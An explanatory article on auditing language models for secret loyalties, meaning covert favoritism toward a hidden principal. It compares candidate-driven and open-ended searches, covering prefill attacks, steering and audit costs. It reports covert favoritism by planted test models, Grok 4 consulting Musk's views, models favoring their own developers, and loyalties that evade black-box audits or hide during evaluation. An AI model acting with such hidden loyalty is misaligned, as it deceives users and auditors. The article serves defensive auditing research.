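# Searching a model's internals for a hidden favored principal: testing named candidates versus open-ended search

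## What a hidden loyalty is and the two ways to search for one

An AI model has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to advance the interests of one person, organization or state, called the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to the model's users, operators or auditors. The loyalty could be as small as a habit of recommending one supplier, or as large as covertly helping a government gain influence over another country's software. Concern has grown as governments and companies use language models for national security, policy and the development of further AI models, where covert favoritism would be very valuable to the principal.

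An auditor can look for a hidden loyalty by feeding the model chosen inputs and reading its outputs (a black-box test). With fuller access, the auditor can also examine and alter the numbers the model computes on the way to an output (a white-box test). Either kind of test can be used in two kinds of search. Candidate-driven search starts from a list of parties that might plausibly benefit and tests each one. Open-ended search, also called hypothesis-free search, looks for unusual behavior or internal activity without first naming a beneficiary. There is little direct evidence on how well either search finds hidden loyalties. Much of what researchers know about searching a model's internals comes from auditing games, in which one group plants a behavior in a model and another group tries to find it. The planted behavior is usually something other than a loyalty.

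### Principal, loyalty and activation condition

Suppose many firms use a language model to help them buy services, and the model favors Brennick Freight, a fictional shipping company. Brennick is the principal. The model recommends it over equally good carriers, but only when the contract is large and the buyer has not yet chosen a carrier. Together, these circumstances are the activation condition. On small shipments and tasks unrelated to freight, the model behaves like any other assistant.

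*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines a narrow secret loyalty as a measurable rise in the probability of outputs that favor the principal, relative to a baseline model. The rise occurs only when the activation condition holds. A model loyal to Brennick should therefore recommend Brennick more often than the baseline does on large undecided contracts, and equally often on all other requests. An auditor who tests only those other requests will find nothing wrong.

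The researchers' own test models favored a particular politician. When a conversation contained evidence that the user held extreme views which would help that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. In new conversations that met this activation condition, the three main models did so about 70% of the time. In similar-looking conversations that didn't meet it, they did so between 1.5% and 2.5% of the time.

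Definitions differ on whether someone must have intended the loyalty. In the abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and operators, auditors and users have not been told about this. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the same paper by the research organization Forethought, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. The first definition suits an auditor better, because tests on a model can show that it favors a particular actor but seldom show who arranged that, or whether anyone did.

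### How widely the loyalty activates and how freely the model acts

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two axes. Activation breadth describes when the model acts on the loyalty, ranging from only after a trigger the attacker fixed in advance, such as a password, to whenever the model, which continually assesses its situation, sees a chance to act. Action-space breadth describes what the model does, ranging from one pre-specified action to whatever it judges useful to the principal in context.

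A Brennick loyalty could sit anywhere on this plane. If both activation and actions are narrow, a code phrase in the buyer's message makes the model print one fixed sentence praising Brennick. If only the activation is broad, the model inserts that same sentence into any conversation where freight comes up. If only the actions are broad, the model behaves normally until the code phrase appears, and then it might skew a cost comparison or leave a rival's best offer out of a summary. If both are broad, the model looks for a chance to help Brennick in every task, including those unrelated to shipping.

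Security researchers call the narrow corner of the plane a backdoor, in which the attacker specifies both the trigger and the behavior. According to the post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an attacker who instills a broad loyalty instead specifies a goal, and the model works out which behavior serves it. Detection methods that reconstruct a trigger by looking for a shortcut from input to output may then fail because there is no trigger to reconstruct. Another post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, treats loyalties at the broad edges of the plane as the most worrying.

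Broad loyalties may be easier to find in a model's internals, though. A model that assesses each situation on the principal's behalf has to represent the principal and the opportunity even when it does nothing, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that white-box methods could detect this deliberation. A password-triggered loyalty might leave such traces only when the password is present. This argument is plausible but untested, since Lamerton and Roger built only narrow loyalties and audited them with black-box methods.

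### A deployed model that looked up its owner's opinions

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. They name neither in their abstract, but the model is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, and the individual is Musk.

Users caught the behavior because Grok 4 displayed its intermediate reasoning and its searches. Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions* credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with spotting it. He asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. His video shows a caption about considering Musk's views, references to 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, and then the answer "Israel." In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traces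 the discovery back through several earlier users of X. He bought a subscription and reproduced the behavior on his first try. His question did not mention Musk, yet the model searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model did not look up Musk when asked a harmless question about the best type of mango.

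The behavior varied from run to run. Willison describes another user's run in which the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine." When Willison replaced "who do you" with "who should one," the model searched more widely and produced a long comparison table. These reports cover individual runs and do not measure how often the lookup happened, so they do not fully support the word "systematically" in the abstract.

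They are even weaker evidence of intent. When Willison asked Grok for its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before a conversation), Grok recited it. The prompt did not mention Musk, and it instructed the model to seek sources from all sides on controversial questions. Willison's best guess was that Grok identified itself as a product of xAI, and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked for Musk's views when asked for its opinion. On 15 July xAI gave much the same account, writing that the model searched for what the company or Musk had said "to align itself with the company." According to a comment in the prompt two days earlier, the behavior was not policy and the underlying model would be fixed. This is the company's own explanation, and xAI had not published a system card, the technical document in which developers usually describe a new model, which would have helped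 outsiders check it.

Outside experts explained the behavior differently. In *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, an Associated Press story in The Journal, the software architect Tim Kellogg said it seemed "baked into the core of Grok," while the computer scientist Talia Ringer thought the model was taking "you" to mean xAI's leadership. Either an accident of training or a deliberate intervention could have produced the searches users saw.

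An earlier Grok episode was easier to explain because the cause was in writing. In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's published system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. As Fortune (2025) reported, xAI's Igor Babuschkin said that the company had removed the instruction once people pointed it out and that Musk had played no part. Anyone can read a prompt, but finding a disposition in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, requires testing.

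Grok 4's lookups were not well hidden either, since anyone who opened the reasoning trace could see them. Detecting subtler favoritism takes statistics. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They compared how each company's models discussed its own stories with how the same models discussed other companies' stories, and with how other companies' models discussed the same stories. On a scale from 0 (no favoritism) to 1 (maximal favoritism toward the model's own company), xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Finke and Casper found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. They state that their data cannot explain the pattern. The companies may have intended it or caused it as a side effect of other choices, or the models may have developed it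 on their own.

### What an auditor can read and change inside a model

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list is often thousands of numbers long and marks a point in a space with as many dimensions. Some directions in this space, called features, tend to correspond to concepts that a person would recognize.

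In a simplified example with three dimensions, the activation at some token is (2, 5, 1) and the direction for Brennick Freight is (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0 + 3 + 0.8 = 3.8, which is how strongly the Brennick feature is active at that token. An auditor would expect a high value where the text mentions Brennick, but a high value in a request for carriers that names no company would be worth investigating.

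Steering means adding a direction to the activations and observing how the output changes. Adding four units of the Brennick direction turns (2, 5, 1) into (2, 7.4, 4.2) and raises the feature's strength from 3.8 to 7.8. If the model then begins to recommend Brennick where it had been neutral, the direction can influence the recommendation. Ablation means removing a direction. Subtracting 3.8 units leaves (2, 2.72, −2.04), which reduces the Brennick feature's strength to exactly zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If the model then stops preferring Brennick, the preference depended on that direction, at least in those conversations.

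All this presupposes that the auditor has the direction. For a company with a known name, one simple recipe is to average the activations over texts about Brennick and subtract the average over matching texts about a rival. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without being given a name. It is a second, smaller network, which researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of features drawn from a large dictionary:

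activation ≈ constant + (strength₁ × direction₁) + (strength₂ × direction₂) + …

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many features at once, so only a few features have nonzero strength on any given token. The features come without labels, so a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and proposes a description. That description can be wrong. For example, a feature labeled "shipping" may respond mostly to Brennick. The dictionary may also have no Brennick feature.

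A Brennick feature alone isn't evidence of loyalty, because any model that has read about the company will represent it, just as it represents the company's competitors. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* proposes looking for asymmetric treatment, meaning that the model reasons differently about actions that help or harm one party, by more than its attitudes toward such parties ordinarily vary. To measure that variation, an auditor needs to run the same tests on control entities, which are similar parties that the auditor has no reason to suspect. For Brennick, these would be other carriers of about the same size, price and public profile.

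### The two searches

Candidate-driven search takes as input the model, a list of candidates (the entities that the auditor has named as possible principals), control entities for each, and a set of situations in which a candidate stands to gain or lose. It then runs as follows:

1. Put each candidate and its controls into the same situations, changing only the name.
2. Record the outputs and the activations, and measure how differently the model treats the candidate.
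3. Steer or ablate the candidate's direction, do the same with the controls' directions, and compare the effects.
4. Flag a candidate if it stands out from its controls by more than chance would explain.

For each candidate, the test produces a measured difference, its uncertainty, and a decision on whether to investigate further. This procedure relies on the observation in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that only a limited number of actors could plausibly have a model trained in their favor, whereas a backdoor trigger could be almost anything. "Is this model loyal to Brennick?" is a well-defined question, even if answering it takes a lot of testing.

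Testing named candidates can miss a principal who isn't on the list. If a model is loyal to a shipping company, an auditor who tests only governments, technology companies and the developer's own executives will get a clean result on all of them. Sometimes testing a candidate similar to the real principal reveals the loyalty. A less selective variant of Lamerton and Roger's model also acted for other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly for those who resembled the intended one politically. Their three main models did so at most once in 100 conversations, and with models like those, testing a similar politician would not have helped.

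Open-ended search takes as input the model, a large and varied body of text or tasks, and a way of saying what is ordinary, such as an earlier version of the same model. It needs no names. A typical white-box version has these steps:

1. Run the text through the model and record which SAE features are active, and where.
2. Rank the features by how odd their activity looks, for instance because they are active where the text gives no reason for it.
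3. Read the top of the ranking and write down an explanation for each item.
4. Turn any explanation that involves a beneficiary into a named candidate, and test it against controls.

An open-ended search of a model's internals produces a ranked list of unusual features with proposed explanations, most of which will have nothing to do with loyalty. A black-box version ranks unusual replies instead. Either version can be run by an investigator agent, a language model that uses a set of tools to carry out an audit by itself.

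In an open-ended search, the auditor must recognize Brennick in the results without having named it in advance. The texts must include a large undecided contract, or the loyalty may not show up. The SAE needs a feature that captures the company, and the ranking must place that feature high enough for someone to read it. The reader must then conclude "favors Brennick" even though "knows about freight" would explain most of the same passages. This last step is the hardest for the auditor, because the right hypothesis has to come from the evidence instead of from a list. It also shows that the two searches can be used together. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* recommends using general anomaly detection to flag suspicious models, then testing those models for specific principals.

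### False alarms, misses and power

A false alarm is a test result that indicates a loyalty where there is none. Lamerton and Roger got one when they gave an investigator agent both the principal and the activation condition. In 20 audits of their smallest loyal model, human readers saw the loyal behavior 40% of the time. The same base model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking output 70% of the time. Without that comparison, an auditor would have had good reason to conclude that the base model had a hidden loyalty. When an auditor reports many findings at once, the false discovery rate is the expected share of them that are false.

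A miss is the opposite error, in which the test fails to detect a loyalty that is there. When Lamerton and Roger's auditors did not know the principal, five black-box techniques, including direct questioning, found nothing in any of the loyal models. Knowing the principal helped only modestly. A test's power is the probability that it detects an existing loyalty, so a test with 80% power misses one time in five.

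The test's power depends heavily on how often its conversations meet the activation condition. In this example, one conversation in 1,000 is assumed to involve a large undecided freight contract, and the model is assumed to favor Brennick in 70% of those, the rate at which Lamerton and Roger's models acted. The chance of seeing the behavior in any one conversation is then 0.0007. The chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.0007)ⁿ, which is about 30% for 500 conversations and reaches 80% at about 2,300. If the auditor suspects freight and writes prompts of which one in ten meets the condition, 23 conversations are enough for an 80% chance.

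These figures are optimistic because they depend on the auditor recognizing favoritism on sight, and a single recommendation of Brennick looks like any other sensible recommendation. The auditor has to show that Brennick comes up more often than equally good carriers do, which takes many more conversations than seeing it recommended once.

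## Listing the candidates and costing the search

An auditor has to test every candidate on the list, and each test takes many conversations with the model. That work is only worthwhile if knowing the right name makes a loyalty much easier to find. Lamerton and Roger measured how much the name helps by auditing the same loyal models at five levels of knowledge about what they were looking for.

### What knowing the principal is worth

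Most of their audits used five static methods, in which the auditor writes all the prompts beforehand instead of adapting them to the model's answers. In direct interrogation, the auditor asks the model whom it is loyal to. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as the start of an admission, and lets the model finish. A variant places those words in what looks like the model's private scratchpad. The auditor can also drop the formatting that marks text as a conversation, so that the model continues a sentence about its secret loyalty as it would continue any other text. In the last method, the auditor writes one opening message and the model writes both sides of the conversation from there.

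Lamerton and Roger tried each method on four loyal models. Three differed in size (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights), and the fourth was the less selective variant that sometimes acted for other politicians. Each combination of model, method and level of knowledge got 30 replies, or 600 per level. The totals below sum the results they report for each model and method.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Replies that revealed the loyalty, out of 600 |
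|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0 |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal | 0 |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 29 (5%) |
| 5 | Both | 62 (10%) |

Knowing the activation condition did not help the static methods unless the auditor also knew the principal. This is the best direct evidence for searching by candidate, although the success rates are low. At level 4, they ranged from 0 to 17% for a single model and method. The highest came from directly interrogating the 7-billion-parameter model, which revealed the loyalty in 5 of 30 replies. With so few replies, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

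Two details of the scoring suggest that a real auditor would do worse. First, the judge was a second language model that had to know the answer, because it counted a reply only if it gave the right principal, activation condition and behavior. An auditor who knows only the principal would have to separate true admissions from invented ones, and models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden loyalties. Second, the researchers checked the judge's positive verdicts by hand and report that 71 of 106 held up, but their detailed results list 103 confirmed cases, so the true rates at levels 4 and 5 may be about a third lower than reported.

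They also used Petri, an investigator agent from Anthropic that holds conversations with a model and scores them. On the two larger models, its scores at levels 1 to 4 were close to its scores for the same models without the loyalty. The scores clearly differed only at level 5, where the auditor knows everything except whether the loyalty is there.

None of these audits used the models' internals. In the ICML version of their abstract, Lamerton and Roger say white-box auditing is probably needed to complement black-box methods. They cite earlier work in which simple classifiers detected planted backdoors from a model's activations, but they did not try this on their own models.

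### Telling the principal from similar names

The right candidate also has to stand out from the wrong ones. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the 7-billion-weight model by swapping in the names of four other politicians and leaving the rest of the audit unchanged. At level 5, the static methods produced the loyal response in 18% of 50 replies for the true principal and in 4% to 8% for the other four. The samples are small, and the plausible true rates overlap, ranging from 10% to 31% for the principal and up to 19% for the others. Petri gave a similar result at level 5, where the true principal scored higher than the alternatives on three of four scales in 20 audits per name.

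The test failed when Petri was given the principal but not the activation condition. The model so rarely acted on its loyalty in those conversations that the test could not distinguish the true principal from the other candidates. An auditor therefore needs both a list of names and, for each name, a good guess about when the loyalty would show.

Swapping names also guards against mistaking a model that would help anybody for a loyal one. The smallest model without loyalty training had no principal, yet it looked loyal in 70% of Petri's audits at level 5. It did so because Petri was posing as an extremist supporter of one politician and the model went along with extreme requests. With another politician's name in the same conversations, the model would probably have looked just as loyal to him.

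### Drawing up the list

To build a list, an auditor can ask who could have influenced the model's training and who would gain from its loyalty. On the first question, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) considers states, the developer's employees, terrorist organizations and AI systems with goals of their own. It rates states as the most likely to tamper with a model, since they can break into networks, recruit employees and compromise suppliers. Outsiders with few resources can plant text on public websites in the hope that a developer trains on it, but they can't control whether it survives filtering. The later stages of training mostly use private data, and tampering with those stages usually takes an insider.

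Access records are a good source of names. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a loyalty is most likely to survive if someone inserts it at the end of training, because no further training can wear it away. An auditor could therefore put people who had access in the final weeks of training near the top of the list. But developers keep updating models after release, so training may have no clear end.

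Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that leaders of AI projects could build systems secretly loyal to themselves and use them to seize power. Banerjee and Aarne also single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. They leave out criminals and other groups that want money, because theft and ransomware pay better for less effort. Leaving out these groups may be sensible for a national security audit, but it would be a mistake for a company auditing a model it uses to buy freight. Brennick Freight and its competitors would gain directly from the model's recommendations, so they belong on that company's list. The model's developer belongs there too, because Finke and Casper found that some companies' models went easier on their own maker.

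An auditor who can read the training data may find the name there. Lamerton and Roger had a small language model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. Even when only about 3% of the training conversations taught the loyalty, one of the three conversations given the top rating was an example of it, so an auditor who read it would have had a candidate at once. A more careful attacker can keep the name out of the data. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment in which researchers removed every overt reference to the United Kingdom from a training set, and a model trained on the rest still became pro-British. A name's absence from the data therefore doesn't rule it out as a candidate.

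The table below sketches a starting list. The routes are mostly those that Banerjee and Aarne describe, and the names and controls are examples.

| Candidate | Possible route to the model | Names to test | Control entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Hacking, recruited employees, planted web text | Country, government, ruling party, intelligence service | States of similar size and press coverage |
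| Political leader | The state's agencies, or pressure on the developer | Name, office, predecessor, successor | Leaders of comparable countries |
| AI company executive | Authority to override security controls | Name, title, company | Equally famous executives with no access to the model |
| Engineer | Direct access to data and weights | Name, username, short biography | People with similar biographies and no access |
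| Commercial supplier | A paid insider, planted web text | Legal name, brands, subsidiaries | Rivals of the same size and price |
| Terrorist organization | Planted web text | Name, acronym, name in its own language, leader | Organizations with similar aims and coverage elsewhere |

Each row lists several names because a model might favor a candidate under one name and not another. A model that learned to favor "Brennick" from marketing material may not react to the holding company's name on an invoice. Testing every alias separately multiplies the number of runs, so an auditor might rotate the aliases through one candidate's runs and examine each one individually only if the candidate stands out.

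An office and the person who holds it need separate entries on the candidate list. Forethought describes a powerful head of state who pushes for military AI to prioritize his or her commands. A model with that loyalty might serve the person or whoever holds the office, and its behavior would differ only when the office changes hands. The auditor can test this by describing a situation in which the leader has lost an election and seeing whether the model helps the old leader or the new one.

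One test of a group, such as a political party, could stand in for tests of all its leaders, but the evidence for this shortcut is mixed. Lamerton and Roger's less selective model acted in 9 of 17 conversations for the politician it confused most with its principal, and in 0 of 11 for the one it confused least, so a test of the principal's political circle might well have detected it. The same test would probably have missed their more selective models. Testing the group makes sense as a quick first check, but the important members still need their own tests.

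Whoever draws up the list may have reasons to keep certain names off it. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* argues that the US executive branch has a strong incentive to catch a model that favors an AI company or a foreign power. The same officials have much less reason to test for loyalty to their own leadership, and a developer's internal auditors may be reluctant to test for loyalty to the chief executive. An outside auditor could fix this by including both the government's leadership and the developer's chief executive on the list by default.

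### Choosing control entities

A control should resemble the candidate in everything that affects how a model ordinarily treats it, especially the amount of text about it. A model has usually learned a famous executive's opinions and almost nothing about a junior engineer, so comparing the two would mostly measure fame. Another obscure person would be a better control for the engineer. Obscure candidates also allow a quick check that famous ones don't. If the model has learned a lot about an engineer whom the public web barely mentions, somebody may have put that information into the training data.

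Controls can also be too similar to the candidate. The less selective model acted for a politician other than its true principal in 9 of 17 conversations. If an auditor had tested the true principal with that politician as the only control, the difference would have looked small, and the auditor might have cleared a loyal model. Using several controls that vary in their similarity to the candidate avoids this, because the least similar ones would still show a gap.

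Another control tests the same candidate on models from other developers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that one principal is unlikely to have compromised every AI company at once, so these models can serve as a check. If five unrelated models prefer Brennick by the same margin, Brennick is probably just a good carrier. The check works less well when one company's model is far ahead of the rest, because differences in ability can look like differences in loyalty.

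### Principals that a list leaves out

The training text might never name an engineer and instead describe the person who founded a certain team and likes a certain brand of tea. A comment on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* mentions a similar experiment, in which researchers trained a model on harmless-looking biographical details of Adolf Hitler, such as his dog's name, and the model inferred that they described him. Testing the name "Hitler" might well have exposed this, because the model had already learned about him and connected the details to his name. If the model had never read about the engineer, it would have no name to connect the details to, so testing the engineer's real name wouldn't help. Adding short biographies to the list, as in the table above, covers insiders the auditor already suspects, but not people the auditor has never heard of.

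The favored entity may also differ from the person who profits. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scheme in which an attacker makes models too optimistic about certain securities, buys those securities and profits when other people act on the models' advice. They consider the scheme impractical, but it shows how a list of possible principals can miss a bias. The trader is the principal, yet the trader's name never appears in the model's output, so an auditor who tests traders will find nothing. Testing the securities will reveal the bias without showing who benefits. In domains such as finance, the candidate list should include the things a principal could own as well as the possible owners.

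Banerjee and Aarne also worry that a misaligned AI system could tamper with the training of its successor. Adding the developer's earlier models to the list takes little extra effort, even though they aren't people, organizations or states.

A sweep sometimes fails even when the principal is on the list, because the loyalty activates only when the input contains a password. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* acknowledges that listing principals helps less in this case. The auditor can place the right name in a thousand realistic situations and see ordinary behavior every time.

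### The cost of a sweep

Lamerton and Roger propose auditing every pair of a principal and an activation condition and comparing how often the loyal behavior appears. The number of audits is:

audits = conditions × principals × runs per pair

They give 20 Petri runs per pair, plus a judge model to evaluate them, as an example of a reasonable budget. An auditor with 200 candidates, 10 conditions and 20 runs per pair needs 200 × 10 × 20 = 40,000 runs. Testing 40 shared control entities under the same conditions adds 8,000.

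They call this kind of brute-force search "computationally prohibitive" even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. But *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 high-priority principals (senior officials of adversary and allied states, and the heads of AI companies), or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider, and calls either number "tractably small." With 10 conditions and 20 runs of each, 25 principals take 5,000 audits, and the longer lists take 100,000 to 400,000.

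Neither source gives a price, so this is a rough estimate. If one run produces a 5,000-token conversation, and the tested model, the auditing agent and the judge each process it once, the run uses 15,000 tokens. The sweep of 40,000 runs then uses 600 million tokens, which costs $3,000 at an assumed average price of $5 per million. Even if real audits were ten times as long, a large developer could easily afford the sweep, so "prohibitive" seems too strong for a list of 200.

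People's time is likely to cost more. If the judge flags 10% of the conversations, or 4,000, and a person needs five minutes to check each one, the checking takes 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. This checking is hard to skip because Lamerton and Roger report that about a third of their judge's positive verdicts on the static audits were wrong.

The number of conditions can also grow quickly. A loyalty to Brennick might depend on the contract size, the buyer's country, the type of cargo, the urgency and the buyer's seniority. If each of these has four possible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing 200 candidates under all of them takes about 4 million audits, more than most auditors could pay for or check. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes the limited number of plausible principals as a "tractable defensive foothold," but that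 doesn't limit the number of conditions.

Reading activations takes much less compute than running an audit. The model can read a whole prompt in one forward pass, a single trip through its layers, but it needs another pass for nearly every token it writes. A full audit run also needs the auditing agent and the judge. Reading the activations on a 200-token prompt uses 200 tokens, while the run assumed above uses 15,000. For 40,000 prompts, the total is 8 million tokens instead of 600 million, or 75 times fewer.

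Using prompts that do not name a candidate saves even more compute. An auditor could write 20 requests for each of the 10 conditions, run all 200 through the model once, and then measure how strongly each candidate's direction is active. Measuring another candidate only requires multiplying the activations by another direction, which takes almost no compute compared with the forward pass. The auditor also has to compute each candidate's direction, but only once. This sweep could cover thousands of candidates.

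A forward pass is limited because it shows what a model represents, not what it would do. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that narrow loyalties may leave a fainter trace. For now, it seems sensible to use activations to decide which candidates to audit fully first, but not to drop a serious candidate because its activations look normal.

### How long the list should be

A longer list is more likely to include the true principal, but on a fixed budget it leaves fewer runs for each name. If the model does have a hidden loyalty:

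chance of finding it = chance that the principal is on the list × power

Power depends on whether one of the tested conditions activates the loyalty and on whether there are enough runs to notice.

This example uses assumed inputs. The auditor tests 10 conditions, with a 60% chance that one of them activates the loyalty. Under that condition, the model shows the loyal behavior in 18% of runs for the true principal and 6% for anyone else, which is close to what Lamerton and Roger saw in their static swap test. The auditor flags a name-condition pair when its count of loyal runs is high enough that a wrong name would reach it at most about 3% of the time. The chance that the list includes the principal is a guess: 40% for 25 names, 65% for 200 and 80% for 1,000.

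| Candidates | Chance that the principal is listed | Runs per pair with 40,000 audits | Chance of success | Runs per pair with 400,000 audits | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 160 | 24% | 1,600 | 24% |
| 200 | 65% | 20 | 19% | 200 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 4 | 7% | 40 | 36% |

In the middle row with 40,000 audits, the auditor runs each pair 20 times and flags it at four or more loyal replies. The true principal reaches four about 50% of the time, and a wrong name about 3% of the time. Multiplying the 50% by the 60% chance of a suitable condition gives a power of 30%, and 0.65 × 0.30 is about 19%.

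On the smaller budget, the short list gives the best chance of finding the principal, even though it probably leaves the principal out. With 1,000 candidates, the auditor gets only four runs per pair, too few to tell a rate of 18% from one of 6%. The larger budget doesn't improve the short list's chances, because it already had enough runs. Its chances are limited by the missing names and by the 40% chance that none of the tested conditions activates the loyalty. On this budget the list of 200 does best, slightly ahead of the list of 1,000.

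These figures are probably too high. With 200 candidates and 10 conditions, a 3% false alarm rate would flag almost 60 of the 2,000 pairs by chance. The auditor would need a stricter threshold, which would lower the test's power. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also points out that models can sometimes tell when someone is evaluating them. A model that hides its favoritism during tests would lower every number in the table.

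Because runs are limited, Lamerton and Roger advise ranking candidates by threat model, that is, by who is most likely to have planted a loyalty and how much harm it could do. Under the table's assumed inputs, the first 25 names have a 40% chance of including the principal, or 1.6% each. The next 975 names, which complete the longest list, have another 40%, or about 0.04% each. A run on one of the first 25 names is therefore about 40 times as likely to test the true principal as a run on one of the later names.

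The sources disagree somewhat about which candidates should rank highest. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers, and employees and terrorist organizations as moderately likely, though they think terrorist organizations are less likely than states to succeed. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks company leaders alongside states because leaders have access to training, can get around monitoring and will probably be among the last employees whom AI replaces. It treats other technical insiders as low priority, while Banerjee and Aarne warn that junior engineers work directly on the data and weights and attract less attention than executives do. An auditor could reconcile these views by running a full test for each executive and screening the engineers with forward passes, which take little compute.

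Lamerton and Roger also suggest reducing the number of conditions, either by semantic similarity or by what they call behavioral fingerprints. For Brennick, semantic similarity would mean testing "a large undecided contract" once instead of testing a $2 million contract and a $3 million one separately. Fingerprints could be signs that the model already behaves oddly in some area, such as freight advice that differs from an earlier version's. They don't try either method on a secret loyalty in their paper, and an auditor who merged the two contracts and kept the smaller one would miss a loyalty that activates only above $2.5 million. An auditor with spare runs could test a few of the merged conditions separately, and could move more runs to a candidate as soon as it begins to stand out.

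## Testing one candidate inside the model

Once a name is near the top of the list, the auditor has to find out whether the model treats it differently from similar names, which serve as controls, and which part of the model's internals any difference depends on. As in any candidate-driven search, the auditor first scores decisions that differ only in the entity named. The auditor then finds features or directions tied to the candidate, steers with them, ablates them, and repeats both interventions with the controls' directions and with random directions of equal size.

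In its research agenda, Forethought asks researchers to find out whether white-box auditing works on secret loyalties, so much of the evidence below comes from other behaviors. The example is again Brennick Freight, and all numbers about it are invented.

### Scoring the favoritism

The auditor writes 120 freight requests, each with two offers on equal terms, one from Brennick and one from a rival that stays the same throughout. The model has to answer A or B. The auditor reserves 60 requests for finding directions and scores the other 60. Before the model answers, it assigns a probability to each letter, and the auditor records:

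score = ln(probability of the named carrier ÷ probability of the rival)

If the model gives Brennick 70% and the rival 30%, the score is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85. An even split scores 0. Reading the probabilities takes one forward pass per request, while estimating them from sampled answers would take dozens of runs. Each request runs twice, the second time with the letters swapped, in case the model tends to pick whichever offer comes first.

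The auditor then replaces Brennick's name with each of 19 controls. Suppose Brennick averages 0.85 and the controls average 0.09, ranging from −0.12 to 0.31. The entity-swap score is the difference between those averages, 0.76. Brennick scores highest of the 20 names, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the model treated them all alike. With only five controls, it would happen one time in six, which makes the ranking weak evidence. An auditor who tests many candidates needs a stricter threshold than one in 20.

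Some of the gap may reflect Brennick's ordinary reputation. If another developer's model shows a gap of 0.20 on the same requests, 0.56 is left to explain. The comparison model needs about as much information about the candidate as the suspect model has. In *r2_rep*, a model card from a hackathon on secret loyalties, bookxd (2026) advises against comparing with the original base model for this reason. The experiment used invented software vendors, and the base model had not been trained on what they sold.

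Small differences in wording can affect the score more than a hidden loyalty does. When bookxd added a single clause hinting at one vendor's advertised strength, that vendor's share of the recommendations moved by up to 41.5 percentage points in a model with no loyalty. If Brennick advertises refrigerated trucks, a model asked about frozen fish will favor it for reasons unrelated to loyalty. The auditor can keep that request only if the controls also advertise refrigeration.

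The requests also need to cover both sides of any suspected condition. In bookxd's experiments, training was meant to make models favor a vendor called Quillory when the buyer worked in a regulated industry. In several models, naming an unregulated industry changed the recommendations instead. Comparing regulated buyers with buyers of no stated industry revealed a condition in one of four set-ups, while also testing unregulated buyers revealed one in all four. For Brennick, an auditor would test large contracts, small contracts and contracts of no stated size.

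Entity swaps have exposed favoritism in deployed models. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt from a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In another experiment, coding agents graded answers that were all written by one model but labeled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labeled as Claude Opus 3's than to those labeled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets.

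Telling Claude Code to grade fairly removed its bias, though the same instruction did not work on Codex. An auditor who asks for an impartial recommendation may therefore suppress the behavior being tested. It seems better to demand a firm choice without mentioning fairness. Finke and Casper offer a little support for this. For each of the four companies whose models were lenient toward their own maker, they picked the most favorable answer from the company's newest model. All four answers came from two of their 25 prompt templates, both of which asked the model to commit to a single position.

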